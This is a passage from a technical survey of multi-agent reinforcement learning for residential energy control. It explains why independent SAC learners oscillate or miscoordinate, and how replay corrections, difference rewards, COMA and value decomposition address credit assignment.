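Tabular Q-learning provably finds the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the transition and reward probabilities stay fixed. Each update moves the estimate towards a noisy target, and the noise averages out only if all the targets come from the same problem. When neighbouring buildings are also learning, each of their updates creates a new problem with its own best values $Q^*_k$.

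A shrinking learning rate makes the lag worse, because with a rate of $1/n$ for the $n$-th sample, the estimate is a plain average of everything the agent has seen. Suppose a home has tried each hour 100 times while its neighbour charged in A, and the neighbour then moves to B for good. The home needs another 100 samples of each hour before its estimates even rank the two hours correctly.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, concludes that single-agent proofs do not directly apply without stationarity, and that independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, though they often perform acceptably in practice.

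### Weather changes too, but it does not react

A controller trained in January may do badly in July, and a new tariff can suddenly make a good schedule expensive. Researchers also call this non-stationarity, but *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) treats it as a somewhat different problem because the environment itself causes the change.

Changes in season, tariff and neighbours' behaviour call for different remedies. The sun does not respond to how a home charges its battery, and if the agent observes the date and temperature, one fixed rule can describe the whole year. A tariff change alters the best schedule, but the new one then stays the same while the agent learns it. Neighbours do respond to each other, so home 1's move to hour B makes hour A the better choice for home 2. To make the problem stationary again, the agent would have to observe its neighbours' policies,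 which are neural networks with thousands of weights.

Real districts have both kinds of change at once, as *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for teams of agents in general. A designer can separate them in a simulator by freezing all the agents except one. Any drift that remains comes from the weather, the calendar or the tariff.

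### The moving target

If two homes both start in hour A and each day move to the hour that was empty the day before, they never settle, because each move would have been right a day earlier. If they take turns instead, home 1 moves to B, home 2 stays in A because it now has that hour to itself, and the cost stays at 18 after that single move.

*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates the moving target with a common example, rock-paper-scissors. One player favours paper, so the other learns to play scissors, then the first learns to play rock, and so on. No pair of fixed choices would satisfy both players, so some chasing is unavoidable. The two homes have two such pairs but fail to settle on either, purely because they change their choices at the same time.

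The problem also occurs with batteries that can charge at any rate. Suppose $N$ homes can split their charging freely between two hours, and hour A has $D$ kilowatts more load than hour B. If each home takes the others' load as given, its best choice is to move $D/2$ from A to B, which would remove the whole imbalance. When all $N$ homes do this, the total shift is $ND/2$ and the new imbalance is $-(N-1)D$. With ten homes, an excess of 1 kW in hour A becomes an excess of 9 kW in hour B. The imbalance grows each round until the homes have no more load to move.

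Jacquot and colleagues proved convergence for households that choose their best plan one after another, and observed that letting them all choose in parallel can prevent it. They also proved that, under a condition on the prices, households that update simultaneously do converge if each takes a gradient step of fixed size instead of jumping to its best plan. Simultaneous learning therefore converges here if the steps are small enough. In the ten-home example, a step one tenth the size of the best reply would remove the imbalance in one round.

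When households take turns, the process cannot cycle if there is a potential function, because each household's best reply lowers the same shared quantity. *Demand Response in the Smart Grid* (2017) shows this for quadratic costs. Without a potential function, the process can cycle. *Investigation on Demand Side Management Techniques in the Smart Grid* (2014) gives a small load-scheduling game in which players who take turns repeat the same moves forever, although simulations with data from 100 Italian households did settle.

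SAC agents take gradient steps instead of jumping to a best reply, so their behaviour lies somewhere between the two extremes, depending on the learning rate and the number of updates per simulated hour.

### Stale replay

SAC learns from a replay buffer, and the buffer describes neighbours who have since changed. Suppose the partner chose hour A in 80% of the stored samples but now chooses it 20% of the time. With the shared reward, the average values are:

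| | Partner picks A | Value of hour A | Value of hour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the buffer | 80% | $-32.4$ | $-21.6$ |
| Now | 20% | $-21.6$ | $-32.4$ |

The critic fits the upper row because that is what the data contain. The actor then moves towards hour B, which the partner now uses most nights.

SAC's off-policy design does not correct this. The next action in each target comes from the agent's current policy, but the reward and next observation come from the replay buffer and still reflect how the neighbours behaved when they were recorded.

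In building control, the replay buffer may never discard old data. A buffer of a million steps, a common default, would hold 114 years of hourly data from one home. While such a buffer is still filling, the agent draws old samples more often than new ones, as *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes. This happens because an early sample is available for every later draw. Over a ten-year training run with a constant batch size, the agent draws a step from the end of the first year about 22 times as often as one from the end of the ninth.

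The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts buffer size and the freshness of data among the choices that define an algorithm. Old data can do harm, but a long buffer also damps oscillation, because the agent responds to its neighbour's average behaviour over several years instead of last night's change.

### Entropy and the quantal response equilibrium

If home 2 picks hour A with probability $q$, the shared reward makes hour A worth $18-36q$ more to home 1 than hour B. In terms of that difference, a SAC agent with temperature $\alpha$ picks A with probability

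$$p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{18-36q}{\alpha}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The agents can rest only where each one's probabilities are the right response, in this softened sense, to the other's. Game theorists call such a point a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it for SAC-style agents as a joint policy in which no agent can raise the sum of reward and entropy bonuses by changing its own policy alone. Each agent's policy then has the form

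$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\big[Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big]\Big)$$

According to *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021), every game with finitely many actions has a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), and when the temperature is zero, the QREs are the Nash equilibria.

Both homes flipping a coin is a QRE at every temperature. Whether there are others depends on how strongly one home reacts to the other. At $q=\tfrac12$ the slope of the formula for $p$ is $-9/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is above 9, a small lean by one home causes a smaller lean by the other, and both die out. Below 9, the other home's lean is larger, and two more resting points appear, with one home mostly in A and the other mostly in B. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, worked out the resting points of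 every two-player, two-action game, and their general condition gives the same threshold.

The homes may still not reach the split solutions. The table compares the stable resting point with what happens if both homes start with a 60% probability of choosing hour A and repeatedly switch, at the same time, to the probabilities given by the formula.

| Temperature | Stable resting point (chance of A for each home) | Cost there | Simultaneous jumps | Average cost |
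|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 50% and 50% | 27.0 | Both settle at 50% | 27.0 |
| 8 | 78% and 22% | 24.3 | Both swing between 78% and 22% | 29.7 |
| 4.5 | 98% and 2% | 18.7 | Both swing between 98% and 2% | 35.3 |

Lowering the temperature improves the best outcome but worsens the oscillation. Kianercy and Galstyan prove that the cycles vanish in the limit of infinitely small learning steps. The agents then reach a resting point at any positive temperature, and below the threshold the coin flip is unstable, so a slight difference between the homes grows into a split. The oscillation in the table comes from the step size, as it did without entropy.

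How small the steps must be follows from the same slope. Suppose each home corrects its value estimates by a fraction $\eta$ of the error in each round, as in Q-learning, and then applies the softened choice. Near the coin flip, the joint swing dies out if

$$\eta<\frac{2}{1+9(N-1)/\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of homes that share the reward. For two homes at a temperature of 4.5 the limit is two thirds, which is generous. For 100 homes at a temperature of 9 it is 0.02. Every additional home adds to the group's reaction, so a learning rate that works in a pilot of five buildings can produce herding in a district of a hundred. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) has a related numerical result for randomly generated games: the exploration rate that guarantees a single resting point rises with the number of players.

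The algebra assumes exact average rewards and two possible actions. A real SAC agent has noisy estimates and a continuous range of charging rates, so the limits are a guide to the direction of the effect but not its size. SAC's automatic temperature also changes during training, usually from high to low, so a district may move from the region of independent coin flips into one where splitting and swinging are both possible. A slow drop in temperature helps in the two-home game, because the homes shift gradually from coin flips to splitting. It can do harm in games where the partners gain by choosing the same action. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) shows that raising exploration and then lowering it can lead such agents to the option that is safer against a random partner, even if the other option gives a higher reward.

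### Does independent SAC have to fail?

Descriptions of independent learners in the energy literature can sound final. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Privacy-Preserving Load Scheduling in a Residential Microgrid*, for example, write that learning becomes "highly unstable" when every household trains by itself. Spelled out, the case against independent SAC runs as follows:

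1. While the neighbours learn, each agent's rewards and transitions keep changing.
2. The proof that a single learner converges therefore no longer applies.
3. The replay buffer trains the critic on behaviour that the neighbours have abandoned.
4. The entropy bonus keeps all agents partly random, which makes everyone's reward noisier.
5. Independent SAC therefore ends in oscillation or a poor joint plan, and training with shared information does better.

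How much the rewards change depends on how the designer sets them. They do not change under a fixed tariff with individual rewards and change most under a fully shared penalty on the district load. With the shared penalty that Mohammadi and colleagues used, independent SAC agents spread the effort evenly but did not keep the district close to its target load.

Independent learners may still converge where the earlier proof no longer applies, and other theorems cover part of the gap. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) proves that agents with an entropy bonus reach a QRE in any potential game, even when they update simultaneously and independently. Potential games include those with a fully shared reward, for which the bound on the number of steps to an approximate Nash equilibrium does not grow with the number of agents. *Linear Convergence of Independent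 Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends fast convergence to a wider range of games if the entropy bonus is large enough, but the agents then converge to a point that is not close to a Nash equilibrium. Both results require the exact value of each action against the other agents' current policies, which a replay buffer does not provide.

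The performance lost to entropy depends on the district. Permanently random policies hurt performance in a district of two homes but barely affect one of a hundred similar homes, where randomness helps stop the homes from all acting at once. The premise about noise is therefore weakest in large districts, where the step-size problem is worst.

*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) directly tests the premise that stale replay data harms independent learners. The experiments trained teams of three or five soldiers in the video game StarCraft, each with its own Q-learner, against the game's built-in opponent. Agents with an ordinary replay buffer beat agents without one in every setting, even though some of their data was stale. Without replay, the agents overfitted to their own latest behaviour once they had stopped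 exploring. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), independent learners with a replay buffer won about three times as often as MAPPO on a three-soldier task in a similar game, while IPPO, which has no replay buffer, never won. These learners were trained to reach goals instead of maximising a designed reward, so the result is evidence that independent learners can use replay, but not that SAC in particular would work.

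Comparisons of whole algorithms do not support the claim that independent SAC always loses. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) trained 16 algorithms on 20 simulated business relationships in which the agents' interests partly overlap. Independent SAC was the best independent learner in all four groups of tasks. The table shows its return relative to the best method with centralised training in each group.

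| Group of tasks | Independent SAC against the best centralised training | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | $-4.8\%$ | $-6.7$ to $-2.8$ |
| Trust | $+7.7\%$ | $+2.8$ to $+13.1$ |
| Collective action | $+11.8\%$ | $+6.6$ to $+19.4$ |
| Reciprocity | $-2.9\%$ | $-6.8$ to $+1.5$ |

The reward mattered as much as the algorithm. In one task, modelled on Apple's app store, the best independent learner led by 8.1% when each agent received only its own payoff. It trailed by 1.7% when the reward included part of the partner's payoff and by 3.5% when the reward was fully shared. Switching from the private to the partly shared reward changed the leader in 11 of the 20 tasks. This fits the account above, in which neighbours disturb a learner only through its reward, but the tasks are stylised games with no batteries or weather.

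*CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2025) is closer to building control in one respect, because each agent controls a body with simulated physics. Groups of 8 or 32 robots had to reach their goals without colliding. The figures are the share of robots that arrived.

| Algorithm | Critic | Open map with obstacles | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent SAC | Separate | 11.5% | 4.7% |
| Multi-agent SAC | Centralised | 28.1% | 10.5% |
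| Independent DDPG | Separate | 33.5% | 16.7% |
| MADDPG | Centralised | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| IPPO | Separate | 41.0% | 21.3% |
| MAPPO | Centralised | 83.0% | 56.8% |

Independent SAC did badly here. A centralised critic more than doubled its score but ruined DDPG's. Independent DDPG, which also learns from replayed data but has no entropy bonus, did about three times as well as independent SAC after the same amount of training, so stale replay alone cannot explain SAC's result. The entropy bonus is one possible cause, and Salazar-Peña and colleagues also blame entropy for the collapse of their decentralised SAC agents in a simulated energy market.

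Changing neighbours, the lack of a convergence guarantee and old data are real problems for independent SAC, but they do not make failure certain. It can still work well, and how well depends on the reward, the number of agents and the size of the updates.

### Remedies that keep the learners independent

The earliest fixes for stale replay data gave up most of the benefits of replay. According to *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Foerster and others turned off the replay buffer in 2016, and Joel Leibo and colleagues kept only recent experience in 2017. Foerster and colleagues' StarCraft paper, also from 2017, proposed two ways to keep a long buffer.

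One method is importance weighting, in which the agents store the probability of the neighbours' actions with each sample. When they replay a sample, they multiply its error by the ratio of the current probability to the stored one. In the example of the partner who went from 80% to 20%, samples in which the partner chose A are weighted by $0.2/0.8=0.25$ and the others by $0.8/0.2=4$. The weighted averages are $-21.6$ for hour A and $-32.4$ for hour B, which are the current values.

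The correction reduces the effective sample size because a few samples receive most of the total weight. In the example, a buffer of 1,000 samples is equivalent to only about 310 (1,000 divided by the mean squared weight, 3.25). With nine partners who all change in the same way, the reductions multiply, and about 40,000 stored samples are equivalent to one. Foerster and colleagues therefore capped the weights at 2. The cap leaves some bias, and in the example the estimates become $-24$ and $-30$, which are in the right order but too close together. To compute the weights, each home must also know how likely its neighbours were to act as they did when the sample was stored and how likely they would be to do so now, so the homes are only loosely "independent".

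The other proposal, the fingerprint, is simpler. To show how old a sample is, each agent's critic receives the training iteration and the exploration rate from when the sample was collected as two extra inputs. The critic can then learn different values for the neighbours' early and late behaviour. For SAC, the natural counterpart of the exploration rate would be the temperature.

In the StarCraft tests, the fingerprint helped networks without memory a great deal, importance weights helped them slightly, and combining the two added nothing. Networks with memory gained less, and in the three-soldier task neither fix helped them. Foerster and colleagues found that this was because soldiers move erratically early in training, so a network that remembers the last few seconds can already tell roughly when a sample was collected. A building agent that sees the district load over several days might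 pick up similar clues, but none of these studies tested this.

Sampling recent experience more often is the simplest fix, but according to *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), it remains unclear when such schemes reliably beat uniform sampling. *Policy as Data* (2026) describes the trade-off for a single agent: a short window keeps the data close to current behaviour but makes the estimates noisier, while a long one pulls them towards old policies. In a building, a short window meant to help the agent adapt to changing neighbours also makes it harder to handle the seasons, because a buffer that holds only the last two months contains no winter data in July.

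On-policy methods such as IPPO do not train on old data. In the robot experiments IPPO beat independent SAC by a wide margin, but Pshenitsyn and colleagues gave the on-policy methods 20 million training steps and the others 2 million, so the comparison does not show which is better for the same amount of data. At one step per hour, 20 million steps take about 2,300 years, which is possible in a fast simulator but not in a real house. Even with fresh data, each agent's environment is still non-stationary, because all the IPPO agents update at the same time.

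Slower and staggered updates address the non-stationarity directly. Smaller learning rates bring a district under the stability limit derived above, and when agents learn at different rates, the slow ones are nearly fixed from the fast ones' perspective. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lists such multi-timescale rules among recent remedies, along with methods that adapt quickly when a teammate's policy suddenly changes. Liu and colleagues update the agents one at a time, in random order, with each agent taking account of the updates before it. They prove that the joint objective never falls and that the policies converge to a QRE. The proof requires a critic that sees every agent's actions, so their method is not independent in the sense used here, and any strict update order needs a coordinator.

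All of these slow the learning down. If 100 homes can correct only 2% of their error per round, an error takes about 34 rounds to halve, and each round needs enough data for an accurate average. A simulator can generate that data quickly, but a pilot collects only 8,760 hourly samples per home each year. Demand may change before the learners have settled, for example because a neighbour buys an electric car.

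## Miscoordination and credit assignment

Small enough learning steps can stop independent learners from continually reacting to one another's changes, but the homes may still settle on a poor plan. Two homes can fail to agree on one of several good plans, or avoid the best plan because it works badly when the other home does not do its part. In a large district, a home may be unable to detect its own effect on a shared reward. These problems can persist even after the other homes have stopped learning.

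### Several equally good plans

The two homes that must each charge in hour A or hour B have two best plans, because either home can take hour A while the other takes hour B. If home 1 follows one plan and home 2 follows the other, both charge in the same hour. Game theorists call the problem of settling on one plan equilibrium selection. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) calls two best plans incompatible if the return falls when one agent follows one plan while the rest follow the other.

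Learning can sometimes lead agents to settle on one of two equally good actions. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied two agents that earn 10 if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. Agents that always choose at random value both actions at 5, so they have no reason to prefer either. When the agents gradually favoured whichever action looked better, small chance differences grew, and the pairs soon agreed. They settled on each action in about half of the 100 trials.

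Claus and Boutilier also tried joint-action learners, which observe the partner's actions and estimate a value for every pair of actions. These did only slightly better because they still rated their own actions by averaging the pair values over the partner's past choices, which gives much the same numbers as independent learning.

Such an agreement holds only between agents that trained together. If home 2's controller fails and an installer replaces it with one from another pair, the two homes have an even chance of charging in the same hour, although both controllers work properly. A fixed convention, such as odd-numbered houses charging first, avoids this. Homes that share one neural network need something similar, such as an identity number in their observations, because identical inputs would give them identical policies.

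### When the best plan looks worst

Suppose a grid operator offers two homes a joint contract to cut their load in the evening. Each home can shed all of its flexible load, part of it or none. A home that sheds fully commits the pair to the contract, which pays well if both deliver and carries a penalty if only one does. Both homes receive the same reward:

| | Home 2 full | Home 2 partial | Home 2 none | Average for home 1 |
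|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 full | 10 | −10 | −10 | −3.3 |
| Home 1 partial | −10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Home 1 none | −10 | 4 | 2 | −1.3 |

The last column gives home 1's average reward when home 2 chooses at random, as it does early in training. Full shedding looks like the worst option, so home 1 abandons it, and home 2 does the same for the same reason. Both end up shedding partially for a reward of 6, and neither can gain by changing alone. If home 2 chooses only between full and partial shedding, full shedding is home 1's best choice only when home 2 sheds fully more than 44% of the time.

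This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it by average payoff. It occurs when each agent's action in a worse equilibrium does better, on average over the partner's possible actions, than its action in a better equilibrium. Matignon and colleagues use a related condition based on worst cases. They call an equilibrium shadowed if one agent's deviating from it alone can lead to a lower payoff than any lone deviation from some other plan. The contract does not meet this condition, because the worst lone deviation from every plan leads to −10, but the averages still mislead the learners.

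SAC's entropy bonus makes this harder to escape. Suppose both homes start with the same nearly random policy, and the temperature falls slowly enough to keep them at a quantal response equilibrium. The probability of full shedding then starts just below one third and cannot rise past it, because at one third full shedding is still the least attractive option. An equilibrium in which both homes mostly shed fully exists only below a temperature of about 6.4, and the homes would have to start near it to reach it. Gradual cooling helped two homes choose different hours, but here it leads them to the worse plan.

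### The test games

Researchers have studied miscoordination mainly in two small games from Claus and Boutilier's paper. In one, the penalty game, two agents each choose among three actions. Two joint actions give a reward of 10, a safe third gives 2, mixing the two good ones gives a penalty $k \le 0$, and all other combinations give 0. If its partner chooses uniformly at random, an agent averages $(10+k)/3$ from either risky action and $2/3$ from the safe one, so the safe action looks better when $k < -8$.

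Later algorithms' results match this threshold. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) turned the game into episodes of 25 rounds with penalties from 0 to −100. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that three comparison methods earned the maximum of 250 when there was no penalty, but only 50, the safe plan's total, when the penalty was −25 or lower. A version of MAPPO with optimistic updates, which give less weight to disappointing outcomes, earned 250 at every penalty.

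The climbing game has three actions for each agent and these shared rewards:

| | Agent 2 picks a | Agent 2 picks b | Agent 2 picks c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks b | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks c | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Each agent's average reward is highest for c, so both choose it at first and receive 5. Agent 2 can then raise the reward to 6 by moving to b, and agent 1 follows, raising it to 7. They stop there because moving to a alone brings −30. Over 25 rounds, the comparison methods earned 150 to 175, or 6 or 7 a round, while the optimistic method earned 275, or 11 a round.

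Optimism can mislead agents when rewards are noisy. Matignon and colleagues describe a version of the climbing game in which the reward for both agents choosing b varies randomly around an average of 7. An agent that discounts bad outcomes would judge that choice mainly by the rounds with high rewards. In a district, mild weather could similarly make a poor charging schedule look good.

More agents make the best plan harder to find. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a climbing game in which $n$ agents earn $n$ if all choose the demanding action, nothing if only some do, and $n/2$ if none does. If each agent has three actions and its partners choose uniformly at random, each easier action is worth $2^{n-2}$ times as much on average as the demanding one. This ratio is 1 for two agents and 256 for ten.

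Exploration has a similar effect even after the agents have found the best plan. Matignon and colleagues give the chance that at least one of $n$ agents explores as $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, where $\varepsilon$ is each agent's probability of exploring. At a rate of 5%, that is about 10% for two homes and 72% for 25, so a contract that requires all 25 homes to deliver would fail in most training hours.

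### One building's share of a common reward

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. If 25 similar buildings have loads that vary independently, and the reward falls linearly as the district load rises, each building accounts for 4% of the reward's variance. Weather that moves all the loads together makes this share smaller.

This slows learning. Suppose a home compares two actions that differ by one standard deviation of its own load. To separate them by two standard errors, it must try each one about 190 times in a group of 25 homes and about 790 times in a group of 100. It needs that many trials of each action in every situation it must learn about, such as a cold evening with a half-full battery. Freezing the neighbours' policies does not solve the problem, because their occupants' power use still varies from day to day.

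One consequence is the lazy agent, which learns to do almost nothing because the others already earn a good reward. If home 1 has a large battery that removes most of the evening peak, home 2's exploration will often make the district's result slightly worse. Home 2 then learns to leave its own battery idle, even though that battery would be useful on the coldest evenings. Qin and colleagues note that fully central controllers can also produce lazy agents and fail on simple cooperative tasks as a result.

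Giving each agent its own reward reduces the noise but does not always improve the outcome. Atrazhev compared individual and joint rewards in level-based foraging, a grid game where agents cooperate to collect food. Individual rewards helped MAPPO and QMIX (a method that combines the agents' separate value estimates) but hurt MAA2C and a simpler relative of QMIX.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward, also called a marginal-contribution reward, compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had done something neutral:

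$$D_i=r(s,a)-r\big(s,(a_{-i},c_i)\big)$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $c_i$ is a default action for agent $i$, such as leaving its battery idle. The second term does not depend on the action agent $i$ takes, so any action that raises $D_i$ also raises the shared reward.

Suppose the reward is minus the squared district load, the load without home $i$'s battery is 100 kW, and the battery discharges 3 kW. The difference reward is then $100^2-97^2=591$. If the rest of the district's load typically varies by 10 kW, the shared reward varies by about 2,000, which is much more than the battery's effect, while the difference reward varies by only about 60.

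The difference reward penalises each home by almost exactly the district's marginal cost of $2L$ per kilowatt-hour, without raising the surplus that a real price of $2L$ would.

The second term is easy to calculate if the reward depends only on the current district load, because the designer can subtract the battery's power from the total. Otherwise the simulator has to run again for each agent. The default action can also be hard to choose. Leaving a battery idle is neutral, but switching off a heat pump makes the house colder.

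*Renewable energy integration and microgrid energy trading using multi-agent deep reinforcement learning* (2021) applies the idea to a small local grid with its own renewable generation. It rewards agents for their contribution to the savings because, with a fully shared reward, each agent would have to infer its own contribution. It also subtracts a baseline from the energy cost, since the raw cost would penalise agents for high demand and reward them for strong wind or sun, neither of which they control.

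### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed a method, COMA, that needs neither extra simulations nor a default action. A centralised critic learns the value $Q(s,a)$ of everyone's actions together. Each agent's update then uses the advantage

$$A_i(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid o_i)\,Q\big(s,(a_{-i},a_i')\big)$$

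The sum is the average value of agent $i$'s possible actions, weighted by its current policy, with the other agents' actions held fixed. In the contract game, if both homes shed fully while home 1's policy is still uniformly random, home 1's advantage is $10-(10-10-10)/3=13.3$.

The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and produces one value for each action of agent $i$. With ten charging levels, it needs ten outputs per home, whereas a network with one output for every combination of the homes' actions would need $10^{25}$ for 25 homes. Continuous charging rates require sampling or a formula to compute the average over actions. Some methods replace this average with a default action, and *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) links the accuracy of the resulting baseline to how well the critic has learned the value of that action.

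Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four small StarCraft battles in which each soldier saw only its surroundings and all the soldiers shared one reward. The table shows the average percentage of battles won over 35 training runs.

| Battle | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Centralised critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
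| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The middle and right columns differ only in the baseline, which added 4 to 10 points. Centralising the critic added 8 to 27 points. The teams had at most five members, and the paper found that exploration, rather than the size of the critic, limited larger teams.

COMA's baseline does not depend on the agent's own action, so it reduces noise without changing the expected direction of the update. For the same reason, it cannot correct relative overgeneralisation. In the contract game, when homes choose at random, the average advantages are −1.8 for full shedding, 1.6 for partial and 0.2 for none, the same ranking as before. Difference rewards also preserve this ranking, and *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a centralised critic alone does not fix relative overgeneralisation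 in the climbing game.

### Splitting one value among the buildings

Value decomposition learns each agent's contribution from the shared reward itself. The simplest version, value-decomposition networks (VDN), writes the joint value as a sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a)\approx\sum_i Q_i(o_i,a_i)$$

Training uses the shared reward to correct $Q_{\text{tot}}$, the sum of the buildings' individual action values $Q_i$, and this updates every $Q_i$. Each building can then choose the action with the highest $Q_i$ using only its own observations. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned mixing function that can use the global state but never falls when one of the $Q_i$ rises. This ensures that the buildings' separate best choices also maximise $Q_{\text{tot}}$.

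Neither form can represent the contract game. The sum that best fits its nine rewards gives both homes shedding fully a value of −5.1, the lowest of all, although the true reward is 10. QMIX fails because it requires home 1 to rank its actions in the same order whatever home 2 does, while the right order here depends on home 2's action. The two-hour charging game has the same problem. More generally, a sum of per-building values cannot represent the term $2e^1e^2$, which couples two buildings through the square of the district load.

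A restricted value function can still be easier to learn than an unrestricted one. *Analysing Factorizations* reports that, in the many-agent climbing game, a network with a value for every joint action could not learn those values in the time allowed, while the decomposed networks at least ranked the easier plans correctly. Qin and colleagues wrote the value of a small residential grid as a sum of household critics. Their method clearly outperformed independent actor-critic learning and came close to a centralised critic.

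### Marginal rewards in simulated homes

The most detailed test of marginal rewards in housing comes from Flora Charbonnier's work at Oxford, first published in *Scalable multi-agent reinforcement learning for distributed control of residential energy flexibility* (2022). *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for the coordination of residential energy flexibility* (Charbonnier, 2023) simulated between 1 and 30 homes, each with solar panels, electric heating, an electric car that could feed power back, and some appliances whose use could be delayed by up to five hours. All homes shared the objective of minimising the combined cost of grid electricity (including a carbon price of £70 a tonne), exports to the local network and battery wear.

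Each home learned separately with a Q-table and observed only the current price, adjusted for carbon. The marginal reward was the shared reward minus what the district would have earned if that home had charged its car immediately and delayed nothing. Charbonnier trained every version ten times and measured savings against a baseline in which every home behaved this way.

With the ordinary shared reward, a single home saved slightly more than the passive baseline, but four homes did £43.47 a month worse per home. Marginal rewards gave a single home high savings, but the savings also shrank as the number of homes grew. The combination that worked at scale was marginal rewards with training data from an optimiser with perfect foresight of the day. With 30 homes, it saved £44.88 per home per month, which was 18.6% of the passive cost and 56.4% of what the optimiser saved.

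These results are better evidence about credit assignment than about coordinating a peak. In Charbonnier's model, the homes' demand does not affect the price, so apart from grid losses the total cost is a sum of separate costs for each home. The homes had almost nothing to coordinate, and each could have learned from its own costs. The shared reward mainly added noise from the other homes. The decline under marginal rewards is harder to explain, because subtracting the passive alternative should have removed most of that noise.

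The extra simulations and optimisations take a lot of computing time. One training run took just over a minute for one home and 41 minutes for 30. *Centralised rehearsal of decentralised cooperation* (Charbonnier, Peng and colleagues, 2023) replaced both with a centralised critic that combines a separate value for each home, as in QMIX. With 30 homes, this method saved a similar amount in about one thirty-ninth of the computing time, but the earlier method was better with fewer than ten homes. The paper also used hysteretic learning, which raises value estimates faster than it lowers them and improved the results for ten homes.

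In the thesis, the critic saved money with QMIX's mixing function but not with VDN's plain sum. The total cost is nearly the sum of each home's cost, so a plain sum should have been adequate. QMIX may have gained more from the extra information its mixing function receives during training than from its more flexible form.

### What a building cannot see

Some failures come from missing information. Suppose 10 of 25 homes have batteries, and the loads of the other 15 vary independently around their forecasts with a standard deviation of 1 kW each. The combined forecast error of those 15 homes has a standard deviation of about 3.9 kW. If each battery controller sees only its own home, the controllers cannot reduce this error, however long they train.

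A centralised critic does not change this, because the actor still cannot see the district load during operation. If a home's observations are the same whether the district is over or under its target, the actor has to respond the same way in both cases and can at best learn a compromise.

If the homes could see the current district load and each corrected a tenth of the error, the ten batteries could cancel it within their capacity. Late information still helps if the errors persist. If the correlation between one hour's error and the next is 0.8, a controller that receives the previous hour's load can cut the error to about 2.3 kW.

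Studies differ in what each home can observe. Qin and colleagues gave every household the total output of the local generators, which equals the district load in their model. The homes in Charbonnier's Q-learning experiments observed only a price that does not respond to their demand. A single observation worked best in tuning, so more information can make learning harder. Mohammadi and colleagues provided an intermediate amount of information by broadcasting a target for the district load to every home, but not the actual load.

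### Telling the failures apart

After checking that the reward favours the intended plan, the designer can often tell these failures apart by running further tests on the trained controllers in a simulator.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same weeks with controllers saved at different points in training | The score swings from one version to the next | Oscillation |
| Retrain one building while the others stay fixed, with the shared reward and then with a difference reward | Only the difference reward leads to an improvement | Credit assignment |
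| Move several buildings to a better plan together, then resume training with little exploration | They keep the new plan, though none could have gained by moving to it alone | Relative overgeneralisation |
| Combine controllers from separate training runs | The score drops, although each original group did well | Incompatible plans |
| Add the district load to each actor's observations and retrain | The score rises clearly over several runs | Limited observation |

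*Negotiated Reasoning* (2023) draws a further distinction between overgeneralisation in execution and in training. Agents have the problem in execution if knowing one another's actions would improve the result. Two homes that choose their charging hour by coin flip have this problem, because home 2 could avoid home 1's hour if it knew the choice. Two homes that have settled on partial shedding do not, since partial shedding is the right response to a partner who sheds partially. Their problem arose in training, where each would have chosen differently had it known the partner's best policy.

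Replacing one controller's actions with a default action is a quick check for lazy agents. If the district's score does not change, either the agent is lazy or its building has nothing useful to contribute. Retraining the agent with a difference reward helps to show which. Too little training can look like poor credit assignment, because extra data helps with both.

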